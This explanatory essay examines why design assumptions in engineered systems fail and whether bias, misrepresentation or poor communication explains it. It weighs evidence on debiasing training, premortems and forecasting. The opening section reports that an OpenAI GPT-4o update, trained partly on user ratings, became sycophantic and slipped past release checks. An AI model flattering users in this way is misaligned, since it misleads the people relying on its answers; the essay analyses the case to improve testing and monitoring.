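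The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

| Check before release | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
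| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide | No objection reported |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | How the model felt in use | Some thought that it "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it, but none of the evaluations that could affect a release tracked it. The expert testers didn't explicitly mention sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

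OpenAI therefore had to choose between good numbers and a vague unease, and it released the update because the users in the trial had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The trial was also a poor check on this change because it relied partly on user ratings, as did the new reward signal. Both were based on the assumption that an answer people like is an answer that serves them. If that was false, training would push the model in the wrong direction and the result would look like an improvement in the trial.

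The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter explanation, gives a figure of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users.

Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or flaws in personality, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good. It planned an optional early trial for some updates and promised to announce even subtle changes. It had also learned that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, so its understanding of its users was out of date.

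The account doesn't include how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, so it can't show whether their hunches deserve more weight, even though this episode makes that seem right. If they had often felt that way, blocking every release that made them uneasy would have delayed many harmless updates, and the decision to go ahead was more reasonable than it looks now.

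### Watching the assumptions after release

No test before release covers everything, so engineers can keep testing their assumptions once the system is in use. Under UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, developers make a structured argument that the product is safe and monitor it with safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the argument. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

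For the delivery robot, the claim is that no approaching car can travel 60 metres in the time the robot takes to cross. The robot can measure each approaching car's speed and multiply it by its own crossing time to get the distance the car would cover. The indicator is the share of cars for which this distance exceeds 60 metres. It accounts for both speeding drivers and a robot slowed by a heavy parcel.

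Suppose the company decides that more than one such car in 1,000 is unacceptable, and the true share is one in 100. Ten robots that each make 20 crossings a day, and measure one car per crossing, will record about four such cars in two days. If the true share were at the acceptable limit, they would record 0.4 on average, and the chance of seeing four or more would be below one in 1,000. Dangerous crossings, at one in 10,000, would happen about once in 50 days. The company would probably know that its assumption was false weeks before a robot made a dangerous crossing.

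The indicator has its own domain assumption, that the robot's sensors detect fast cars and measure their speed correctly. A sensor that misses dark cars in the rain would make the street look safer than it is. An occasional check with a separate speed camera would reveal the missed cars.

Staged release limits the harm while such evidence comes in. The company starts with a few robots on a few streets and adds more only while the indicators stay within their thresholds. Salako and Muhammad describe a formal version called "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer uses the system's safe operation so far to justify only a limited further period, then repeats the calculation. For example, after a million miles without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is three per million miles. If the true rate is within that limit, driving another 100,000 miles would cause at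 most 0.3 failures on average. But a small first stage can't test an assumption that fails only at scale. For example, Waymo's rule for confirming decisions with remote staff worked while the fleet was small.

A developer should also decide before release what would make it withdraw the system. OpenAI's managers weighed the testers' unease when the update was ready and the other results were good, which made it hard to argue for a delay. The robot company could write down that it will close a street to its robots if a car is over the limit in one crossing out of 1,000, and stop the whole fleet after any collision. The developer also needs a safe way to withdraw the system. OpenAI could restore an older model within a day, but a robotaxi that stops where it is may block an ambulance.

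Some researchers want the machine to do part of this monitoring. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, argue that a safety assessment from the design stage can quickly go out of date. Their method recalculates confidence in a car's object detector as light, rain and fog change. Their case study of automated parking shows that the calculation is possible, but not that it prevents accidents.

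Evidence that monitoring works in the field comes mostly from individual cases. OpenAI noticed within days what its tests had missed, and Waymo traced and corrected a school-bus fault within weeks, although violations continued afterwards. In both cases the problem reached the public first, and people found it by noticing bad behaviour rather than through a warning from an indicator tied to a named assumption. A controlled comparison would need similar fleets with and without such indicators, and companies have little reason to run one.

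Outsiders can't do much of this monitoring for them. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), the insurance institute's president, David Harkey, warns that current data collection isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion. Philip Koopman, also quoted in the article, objects that companies' overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. The crash rate per million miles wouldn't have revealed that Waymo's cars depended on quick answers from remote staff. A record of how long the cars waited for each answer could have shown it, if someone had checked the worst hours as well as the average.

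## Is cognitive bias the right explanation?

Cognitive bias is only one reason engineers write down a false assumption. They can also do so because they wanted to hide a cost, because nobody gave them the facts, or because they made a sensible bet that failed. When a design assumption proves false and somebody dies, bias is an easy diagnosis, but the people making it already know the outcome, and this affects their own judgement.

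### Why the missed assumption looks obvious afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it seemed before it happened. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three experiments on it. In the first, students read short accounts of little-known events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read how the campaign had ended, but each read a different ending, and only one was true. Everyone then estimated, from the account, how likely each ending had been.

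| Ending | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate by students who read that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions with four events. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an ending as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, if they had read that it happened. Some of this increase could be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence about how strong each side was. So in the second experiment he asked students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In the third experiment, students guessed what others who didn't know the ending had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high.

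Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account of the campaign mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one set of students, those who had read that the British won rated this fact's relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who had read that the Gurkhas won and 4.28 among those who had read no ending.

Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two failures and one success, which had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found a combined effect of only 0.12. The two failures may be one study listed twice, since both looked for a link with depressive symptoms and report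 the result in nearly the same words. Hundreds of other studies have found hindsight bias, so it is probably real, but its size in a given setting is uncertain.

Accident investigators already know the outcome when they choose which facts to report. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure received an estimated 600,000 pages of records about the 737 MAX. Its staff knew which sensor mattered, but the Boeing employees didn't know that when they wrote the emails in those records.

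Even excellent judgement leaves investigators something to find. Suppose a design depends on 20 independent assumptions, and its engineers are 95 per cent sure of each one and perfectly calibrated. The chance that at least one assumption is false is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

If engineers accept 20 assumptions on the same grounds and the one that is false causes an accident, the accident report will describe an assumption they accepted without proof. It probably won't mention the 19 that were true.

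### What the successful projects would show

Suppose 200 companies build delivery robots, and 160 of them copy the speed of traffic from a road sign instead of measuring it. Ten of the 200 have a serious collision, and eight of those ten had copied the speed. Of the 190 companies without a collision, 152 had copied it too. Both proportions are 80 per cent, so in this example copying the speed made no difference to the chance of a collision. Someone who read only the ten accident reports would see the same shortcut repeatedly, but couldn't tell whether it affected that chance.

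Leaving out successes can also hide a real danger. Before the Space Shuttle Challenger's last launch in 1986, engineers and managers discussed whether cold weather would affect the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. According to the presidential commission on the accident, managers compared only the earlier flights with O-ring damage, which showed no clear pattern across joint temperatures from 53 to 75°F. The full set of flights does show a pattern, with O-ring damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. Challenger's last launch took place in much colder weather than any earlier shuttle flight.

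### Understating costs and risks on purpose

Sometimes people knowingly write down a false figure to get something, such as funding. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, calls this strategic misrepresentation. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86 per cent of projects and were 28 per cent higher on average. If the planners had only been uncertain, they should have overestimated about as often as they underestimated.

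But optimism would also produce errors in one direction. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) rejects it as the main cause because optimistic planners should learn from past overruns, and the estimates had not become more accurate over time. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo disputed the assumption that experts learn from such mistakes. The software professionals' ranges were still too narrow after 20 rounds of feedback, which supports Kahneman and Lovallo's view.

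Interviews are more direct evidence of intent. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) quotes a British planner as saying that planners often know the real costs, and know that high costs reduce the chance of national funding. Flyvbjerg's *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2021) quotes a consultant who once asked an engineer why his cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Such admissions show that deliberate underestimation happens, but not how common it is, and Flyvbjerg and his co-authors wrote in 2002 that they hadn't conclusively proved that lying was the main cause. After long discussions, Flyvbjerg and Kahneman agreed that both explanations are right. They expected bias to dominate when stakes and political pressure are low, and misrepresentation when both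 are high.

Costs can also exceed estimates when nobody is lying or optimistic. Mohanani and colleagues mention the "winner's curse", which arises when a client picks the most competitive bid instead of the most realistic one. Suppose three firms each make an honest estimate for a job that will cost 100, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 25. The lowest estimate will be too low 87.5 per cent of the time and will average about 79, so a client who always picks it will see a typical overrun of about 27 per cent. These figures resemble those for the transport projects only because of the numbers chosen for the example, but they show that picking the lowest bid can lead to regular overruns even when each firm is as likely to overestimate as to underestimate.

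Misrepresentation can affect requirements as well as budgets. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors point out that a project is more likely to survive if its promoters ignore safety concerns at first, even though it will have to deal with them later. A manager who wants a city to approve the delivery robot might leave speeding drivers out of the domain assumptions on purpose. The resulting document would look the same as one written by an engineer who never thought of speeding drivers.

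### Getting used to warning signs, and not hearing about them

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers who launched Challenger were not knowingly breaking the rules. The boosters' designers had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings, but engineers found damage after an early flight. They analysed it and concluded that the safety margin was still sufficient, so flights continued. When later flights brought worse damage, they widened the range they considered acceptable, and each safe return seemed to confirm the decision. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. In her account, schedule pressure influenced the launch by shaping what people at NASA regarded as normal, without anyone having to deliberately risk the crew's lives.

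Engineers can communicate poorly without being biased or under pressure. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one team's software reported the effect of thruster firings in pound-force seconds, while another team's software expected newton-seconds. Each figure was therefore wrong by a factor of about 4.45 when the second program used it, although both teams could have been perfectly calibrated about their own work. Lutz found that poor communication also caused most safety-related interface faults on Voyager and Galileo. Bias training would do little to prevent such faults, but a shared definition of each quantity might.

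### Are the biases really errors?

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes the more basic objection that many supposed biases are sensible rules in the setting where people normally use them, or result from how researchers ask questions. In 1991 he and two colleagues asked people which of two German cities had more inhabitants. When the researchers drew the cities at random, overconfidence almost disappeared. Gigerenzer argued that ordinary quizzes contain too many questions where a usually reliable clue points to the wrong answer. People who were too sure of individual answers still estimated their total number of correct answers fairly accurately, or even too low.

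Kahneman and Amos Tversky replied in 1996 that asking about frequencies can reduce some errors, as they had shown themselves, but doesn't remove them all. One of their experiments involved no trick question or single uncertain event. People estimated that four pages of a novel would contain about 13 seven-letter words ending in "ing". Other people estimated that the same pages would contain about five seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. The second number can't be smaller than the first, because every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter.

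Both sides are partly right about engineers. Jørgensen and Teigen asked about real maintenance tasks, so trick questions probably don't explain the narrow ranges they found. But Jørgensen also found that asking for a minimum and a maximum makes estimates worse, as Gigerenzer would expect. Gigerenzer's argument fits Ariane 5 especially well, because the project team followed a sensible rule, to leave working software alone, in a setting where it didn't apply. Calling this "fixation" adds little to that explanation. The team could have found the problem by asking whether the new setting still matched the old one.

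Critics quoted in Mohanani and colleagues' mapping study complain that one-word labels such as "anchoring" are "vague, insufficient, and say nothing about the processes underlying judgment". The study also suggests that several biases may be the same process under different names. For example, paying too much attention to a number is called "anchoring bias", while paying too much attention to a preselected option is called "default bias". If so, counting the biases in a project doesn't show how many things went wrong.

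### How to tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about when errors should shrink and which way they should go.

| Explanation | Direction of errors | If accuracy pays | Among outsiders with nothing to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive bias | Usually the same for most people | Errors persist | Errors persist |
| Strategic misrepresentation | Whichever way helps the project | Errors shrink | Errors shrink |
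| Gradual acceptance of warning signs | Towards more risk after each success | Errors shrink if someone reopens old decisions | Newcomers notice the warning signs |
| Poor communication | Either way | Errors persist until the missing facts arrive | Outsiders with all the facts do better |
| Honest uncertainty | Both ways | Errors persist | Errors persist |

Bias can be distinguished from honest uncertainty here only by whether the errors lean in one direction, and it takes many predictions to see that. This test can't detect overprecision, which is too much confidence in the accuracy of an estimate, because it doesn't push errors in either direction.

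Some biases have passed these tests. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), Benjamin Enke and colleagues offered students in Nairobi more than a month's income for correct answers to problems that commonly trigger biases, including anchoring. The students spent about 40 per cent longer on the problems, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all. The 46 companies in Jørgensen's experiment had no contract to win, but the client's uninformed budget still lowered their estimates. Forecasts of AI progress look more like honest uncertainty, since experts in the older survey placed about as many milestones too early as too late. More recent forecasts, however, have mostly underestimated the pace of progress.

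The test with outsiders can't prove that anybody lied. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) describes optimism bias as self-deception and strategic misrepresentation as deliberate deception. A manager with a bonus at stake may sincerely come to believe a convenient figure, and an outsider's estimate would be better whether the manager believed the figure or lied about it. To show that somebody lied, investigators need evidence of what that person believed, such as a private estimate that differs from the public one.

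A company could run a version of these tests on its own requirements. It could ask its engineers for sealed estimates of traffic speed, pay a bonus for accuracy, and ask engineers from another project the same question, using the same documents. If the sealed estimates are much better than the figure in the specification, the problem is probably that people are unwilling to write down their real estimates. If both groups are wrong in the same way, better data or training in forecasting would make more sense.

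### Applying the tests to Tempe and the 737 MAX

Nobody has run such tests on the engineers at Uber or Boeing, and the records of the crashes allow only a rough comparison.

Uber gained nothing obvious when its software discarded an object's earlier positions, so misrepresentation probably doesn't explain that rule. An incomplete frame or poor communication between the people responsible for classification and those responsible for prediction is more likely, though the published record doesn't show which. The one-second braking delay looks more like a judgement under uncertainty, because Uber was trying to avoid unnecessary hard braking. That reason is a weaker defence of its failure to alert the operator during that second.

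Uncertainty does little to excuse Uber's reliance on the operator, because Bainbridge had explained in 1983 why people monitor automation badly, and she had no stake in what Uber concluded. Uber did have an interest in needing fewer people, and it had gone from two operators per car to one a few months before the crash. Production pressure could explain that change, but so could managers' sincere belief that one operator was enough.

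Boeing's decisions seem to have had different causes. The FAA does not sell aircraft, yet it had accepted Boeing's assumptions about pilots, which suggests a shared belief more than a lie by the MAX team. But the House committee argues that the FAA had become too close to Boeing, so the agency is not an ideal example of a disinterested outsider.

There is stronger evidence of misrepresentation in how Boeing presented MCAS. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a June 2013 internal email about a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, the speed trim system. The plan was meant to avoid greater certification requirements and effects on pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed to the plan. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS,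 though a jury acquitted one of them in 2022.

Boeing was under commercial pressure throughout the programme because it was competing with Airbus's new A320neo, and the committee describes extensive efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule. Communication also failed when, in 2016, another of Boeing's authorised representatives raised concerns about MCAS inside the company but didn't pass them on to the FAA. The committee's report is limited as evidence because the Democratic majority's staff wrote it after both crashes, when they knew which concerns had proved right.

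Bias remains a plausible reason why Boeing's engineers judged that pilots would cope, and why they called a four-second response typical after one of two pilots had taken more than ten seconds. It does much less to explain why the FAA didn't hear of that result.

### How good is the evidence from software engineering?

The mapping study by Mohanani and colleagues covers research on 37 biases, published between 1990 and 2016. Of its 65 articles, 47 analysed data and 18 were opinion or theory. Thirty used experiments and only six used case studies. Experiments are a reasonable way to find out whether a bias exists, but Mohanani and colleagues warn that showing a bias in a laboratory doesn't establish that it significantly affects real projects.

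Coverage was thin outside project management, with 21 articles on project management and seven on requirements. More than half of the 37 biases appeared in only one or two articles, and Mohanani and colleagues found no replications. Researchers had proposed remedies for six of the biases, but none of the 65 articles provided strong evidence that a remedy works. The review excluded unpublished work, so studies that found no bias may be missing.

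Later work on requirements has not filled these gaps. *On Cognitive Biases in Requirements Elicitation* (Zalewski, Borowa and Kowalski, 2020) analysed 41 reports by software engineering students for signs of eight biases, and concluded that anchoring, confirmation bias and representativeness (judging by resemblance to a stereotype) were the most frequent influences. Student reports can suggest which biases to look for, but they can't show how often professionals make the same errors or what the consequences are.

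In 2025, Hietala and Turhan still described the field as short of real-world studies and too focused on separate tasks. Their paper, which has no results yet, proposes interviewing software professionals, observing their meetings and reading their project documents to find out how biases arise and persist across a whole project. *Cognitive Biases in Requirements Engineering*, a four-page conference paper by Astaiza Soriano and Knauss (2025), considers biases from the perspective of communication. This shift is useful because a biased guess does less harm if a colleague hears it and objects. The 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues did observe developers at work on their own projects, but only 14 developers.

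Very little of this research concerns autonomous systems. Judging by their titles, at most a few of the 65 articles in the mapping study could be about such systems, and the studies from 2020, 2025 and 2026 deal with software development in general. To test whether cognitive bias is the right explanation for faulty requirements in autonomous systems, researchers would need engineers' predictions from vehicle projects, including projects where nothing went wrong. Companies have most of those records and rarely publish them unless an accident forces them to.

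## Do training and forecasting methods reduce the errors?

A method that makes predictions more accurate is useful even if no one can prove that bias caused an earlier failure. Mohanani and colleagues found no strong evidence in software research up to 2016 that any remedy works. Since then, researchers have run better trials of training for developers and software architects. Psychologists and project planners have also tested forecasting procedures that don't rely on changing the people who use them.

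### A workshop for professional developers

Martin Shepperd, Carolyn Mair and Magne Jørgensen tested whether learning about biases weakens anchoring. Their paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, covers 410 developers from 15 companies in seven countries. Just before the test, 118 of them attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on over-optimism, overconfidence, anchoring and other biases, with an example task and some personal feedback. In the test, each developer answered one of two randomly chosen questions: whether they had written more than 1 line of code an hour on their last project, or whether they had written fewer than 200. Everyone then estimated how many lines an hour they had actually written.

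Estimates also differed a lot between countries, and in some countries either everyone or nobody had attended the workshop. To compare the two groups more fairly, the researchers excluded Britain, Nepal and Vietnam, which had unusually low or high estimates, leaving 272 developers. The trimmed means in the table leave out the highest and lowest fifth of the estimates.

| Lines of code an hour | Median after "more than 1?" | Median after "fewer than 200?" | Trimmed mean after "more than 1?" | Trimmed mean after "fewer than 200?" |
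|---|---|---|---|---|
| No workshop (170 people) | 10 | 100 | 13 | 86 |
| Workshop (102 people) | 10 | 30 | 10 | 31 |

The workshop seems to have removed about 70 per cent of the anchor's effect, since the gap between the trimmed means was 73 lines without it and 21 with it. But the median estimate from developers who had just heard a talk on anchoring was still three times as high after the question about 200 lines as after the lower anchor.

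The abstract gives the anchor's effect as 1.19 standard deviations and implies that this fell to 0.72 among people who attended the workshop. But in the results, 0.72 is the difference between estimates made with and without the workshop. Dividing the gap between the ordinary means by the spread within the groups gives about 1.7 standard deviations without the workshop and 1.2 with it. This is a smaller improvement than the raw figures suggest, because estimates were also much closer together after the workshop.

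The researchers randomly assigned developers to anchors but not to the workshop. The developers who didn't attend came from an earlier experiment, and only Poland and Ukraine had people in both groups. The test also came immediately after the training, so it didn't measure how long the effect lasts. Nobody knew the developers' true productivity, so a median estimate of 30 may be no more accurate than one of 100.

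The workshop also covered over-optimism, so it may instead have only made developers more modest about their productivity. If it had weakened anchoring in general, estimates after the low anchor should have risen, but they stayed the same or fell slightly. Shepperd and colleagues similarly suggest that the workshop may have taught people to notice anchors that encourage optimism more than those that discourage it. This matters for safety limits, where the optimistic number is often the low one. Engineers who had learned to distrust optimistic figures would question a 60-metre gap in traffic, but those who had only learned to lower their estimates might shorten it.

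Shepperd and colleagues report that in earlier research, awareness of biases usually had a moderate effect or none. They cite a 2007 study of oil and gas judgements in which awareness reduced overconfidence but had no effect on anchoring, and a 2017 review of teaching in emergency medicine that found no benefit.

### Does training last, and does it transfer?

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) measured bias before training, immediately afterwards and two or three months later. In one of their two experiments, 238 people either played an hour-long detective game or watched a half-hour video about anchoring and two other biases. The game gave players practice and personal feedback, while the video only explained the biases and how to counter them. Anchoring fell by 0.70 standard deviations after the game and 0.80 after the video. Twelve weeks later, among the 192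 people who returned, the reductions were 0.63 and 0.66.

In the other experiment, which included confirmation bias, the game reduced that bias by 1.09 standard deviations immediately and 0.58 after eight weeks, compared with 0.38 and 0.26 for the video. Yet people who had watched the video were initially better at recognising biases and telling them apart, so being able to recognise a bias is evidently not enough to avoid it.

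Everyone in these experiments received some training, so there was no group that only repeated the tests. Practice could therefore account for part of the improvement, although the researchers used different versions of the questions each time. The questions also made it fairly clear that people's judgement was being tested, which a draft specification doesn't do.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, removed that hint. They offered the game about confirmation bias to graduate business students in Paris, who later solved a case in a normal class without knowing it was connected to the game. In the case, the head of a motor-racing team must decide whether to race on a cold day. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed, and another shows the races without a failure. Withdrawing is the better choice, but the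 danger is clear only when the two graphs are read together, as with the data on O-ring damage before Challenger's last launch.

Of the 108 students who hadn't yet had the training, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of the 182 who had. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* reports in the abstract on the journal's website that trained students were 19 per cent less likely to make the worse choice, which matches these figures. Another version of the abstract gives 29 per cent.

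The students chose their own training dates, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Students who trained within three days of the case, before or after it, should have been more alike, yet the gap among them was wider: 48.0 per cent of those trained before the case chose to race, against 72.7 per cent of those trained after it. The result is encouraging, though across the full sample most students trained before the case still chose to race.

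The students' written reasons suggest how the training helped. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students, but not significantly more arguments against it, and they paid no more attention to temperature. An engineer with this training might be less ready to defend a doubtful assumption, but no better at finding the facts that disprove it.

Most other trials of training have used students too. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, combined results from 41 randomised trials and found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations. The average trained student would therefore do better than about 60 per cent of untrained ones. None of the 54 trials in their wider review had a low risk of methodological flaws that could distort its results. Korteling, Gerritsma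 and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, found only 12 adequate studies that retested people after two weeks or more, and only one that tested transfer to different tasks.

Longer courses may do more. Bishop et al. (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, report that a college class reduced four errors by more than 0.80 standard deviations and that the effect lasted at least 16 months. The four included inferring causes from correlations and continuing with a project because of what it has already cost, but not anchoring or overconfidence.

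### Workshops for software architects

Software architects decide how to divide a system into parts and which technologies to use, which is closer to writing requirements than answering a quiz is. In *Is knowledge the key?*, Borowa, Dwornik and Zalewski (2021) gave a presentation on anchoring, optimism bias and confirmation bias to one student team of five, and none to another team. A larger share of the arguments were then biased in the team that saw the presentation. Two teams are too few to show that the presentation did harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

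Practical exercises looked more promising. In *Debiasing architectural decision-making* (Borowa, Jarek and colleagues, 2022), 12 student teams produced one design before a workshop and another after it, and 10 teams reasoned better the second time. However, the two designs were for different tasks, and the teams had already practised on the first.

Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese (2025), in *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making*, avoided both problems. They recruited 16 pairs of people who had worked on the same system, eight pairs of students and eight of practitioners. One person in each pair, chosen at random, attended a workshop of about an hour that taught them to list several solutions and to name at least one drawback and one risk of a solution. Both people then separately suggested improvements to their system while thinking aloud. A researcher labelled what they said without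 knowing which of them had attended the workshop.

| Average count per person | No workshop | Workshop | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of anchoring | 4.13 | 2.75 | Unlikely |
| Signs of optimism bias | 3.13 | 1.13 | Unlikely |
| Signs of confirmation bias | 3.25 | 2.24 | Yes |
| All three biases | 10.50 | 6.31 | Unlikely |
| Drawbacks mentioned | 2.75 | 5.00 | Unlikely |
| Risks mentioned | 2.13 | 3.25 | Possibly |

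The person who attended showed fewer signs of bias than their partner in 12 of the 16 pairs, more in two and the same number in two. The averages make the benefit look more consistent than it was, because one pair of practitioners accounts for just over half of the total reduction. In another pair, the practitioner who attended showed 23 signs of bias and the partner showed six.

The labels also depended on how people talked. A participant who recommended a technology without giving reasons or alternatives was labelled as "anchoring", and the workshop had taught people to give alternatives. The trial is therefore good evidence that architects will use a technique they have just learned, but it didn't test whether their designs were better. The evidence was weakest for naming risks, which is disappointing for safety.

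### Imagining that the project has failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed, and each member suggests reasons why. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) argues that this makes it safe for people with doubts to speak up during planning. The delivery-robot team might imagine that a car has hit one of its robots. An engineer who had kept quiet about the 60-metre rule could then mention speeding drivers without seeming to attack a colleague's work.

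Articles about premortems often repeat a figure of 30 per cent. *The premortem* quotes the original wording, that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. The claim is based on a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, which doesn't support the word "correctly". They asked people to explain events, and varied whether an event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. Whether it was in the past or the future made little difference. People gave longer explanations with more specific incidents when an event was certain, but the experiments didn't test whether those explanations were right. If certainty is what matters, the person leading a premortem should tell the team that the project has failed, not that it might.

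Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010. In their study, *The premortem*, 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic, under five conditions. A premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students were overconfident, and the study couldn't check this because the plan had no outcome to compare their confidence with.

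The thesis *Improving Planning* describes a field experiment that did measure performance. Teams drawn from 52 Army cadets completed six timed exercises, using a premortem for half and a standard military method for the rest. *Premortem light*, apparently an account of the same experiment, reports that with the premortem the teams made better plans, made fewer errors and fixated less, without taking longer overall. This is the best evidence that premortems improve results as well as lowering confidence. But the cadets soon found out whether their plans worked, whereas a false assumption about traffic can go unnoticed for months.

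EFCOG, a group of contractors for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and concluded that they had greatly improved teams' ability to identify risks. This conclusion comes from people who used the method, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison with similar projects that didn't use it.

A premortem is useful mainly when somebody has to test each serious failure it identifies, because people can be wrong about what would happen. Boeing employees asked what would happen to MCAS if its sensor failed, and a colleague gave them a wrong answer.

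### Looking for contrary reasons and missing facts

Another prompt, "consider the opposite", asks people why their first answer might be wrong. Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer tried it in 2000 with car experts who valued a used car after hearing a high or a low price. Experts who first gave reasons against that price were less influenced by it. Shepperd and colleagues say the method has some positive effect but comes nowhere near eliminating anchoring.

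A prompt to think of reasons against the first number or option takes almost no effort to use. The US National Academies' guide *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) recommends this practice, but its appendix on biases doesn't give trial results for it.

"Consider the unknowns" is a technique in which people list what they don't know before judging how likely their answers are to be right. In a 2017 study by Daniel Walters and colleagues, it reduced overconfidence on general-knowledge questions more than considering the alternative answer did. It lowered confidence mainly on topics where people had been overconfident and left it unchanged where they were already well calibrated or too cautious, whereas a warning to "be less confident" would lower it everywhere.

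The two prompts would lead to different work on the robot. An engineer who considers the opposite might argue that 60 metres is too short because some drivers speed. An engineer who considers the unknowns might write "nobody has measured how fast cars travel here", and measuring those speeds would settle the argument. General-knowledge questions are very different from specifications, though, and people can list only the unknowns that occur to them.

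### Forecasting from similar cases

Reference-class forecasting starts with what happened in similar cases and gives only a limited role to people's impressions of the present one. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s. *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Risk Identification* (Emmons, Mazzuchi et al., 2018) lists its five steps, which the robot company could follow before entering a new city. For example, the company might want to predict the speed that only one car in 100 exceeds on a particular street.

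1. **Choose a class of similar cases.** The company finds 50 streets with a 30-mile-per-hour limit where somebody has measured traffic.
2. **Find out how the results vary.** On these streets, the speed in question averages 17 metres per second, with a standard deviation of 2.
3. **Make an estimate for the new case.** The street is narrow and lined with parked cars, so the engineers guess 14 metres per second.
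4. **Work out how good such guesses are.** On earlier streets, the correlation between guesses and measured speeds was 0.4, where 0 would mean that guesses were useless and 1 that they were perfectly informative.
5. **Move the guess towards the average.** The weaker the correlation, the further it should move.

If guesses have the same average and spread as the measured speeds, the corrected forecast is

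$$m + r\,(g - m) = 17 + 0.4 \times (14 - 17) = 15.8 \text{ metres per second}$$

where $m$ is the average of the class, $g$ the guess and $r$ the correlation. In the four seconds that the robot needs to cross, a car at 15.8 metres per second travels 63 metres, so the 60-metre rule is too short. With the engineers' own guess of 14, the car would travel 56 metres and the rule would have seemed safe.

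The forecast still has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{1 - 0.4^2}$, or about 1.8 metres per second. To cover 95 per cent of such streets, assuming a normal distribution, the company should plan for about 18.8 metres per second, which means a gap of 75 metres. Measuring the street would be better, but a company often has to settle its design before it knows which streets it will use.

Unlike bias training, this method adds new facts to the prediction. It also makes deliberate understatement harder, because a reviewer can look up the past cases and ask why the new one should be different.

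### Evidence from transport and other projects

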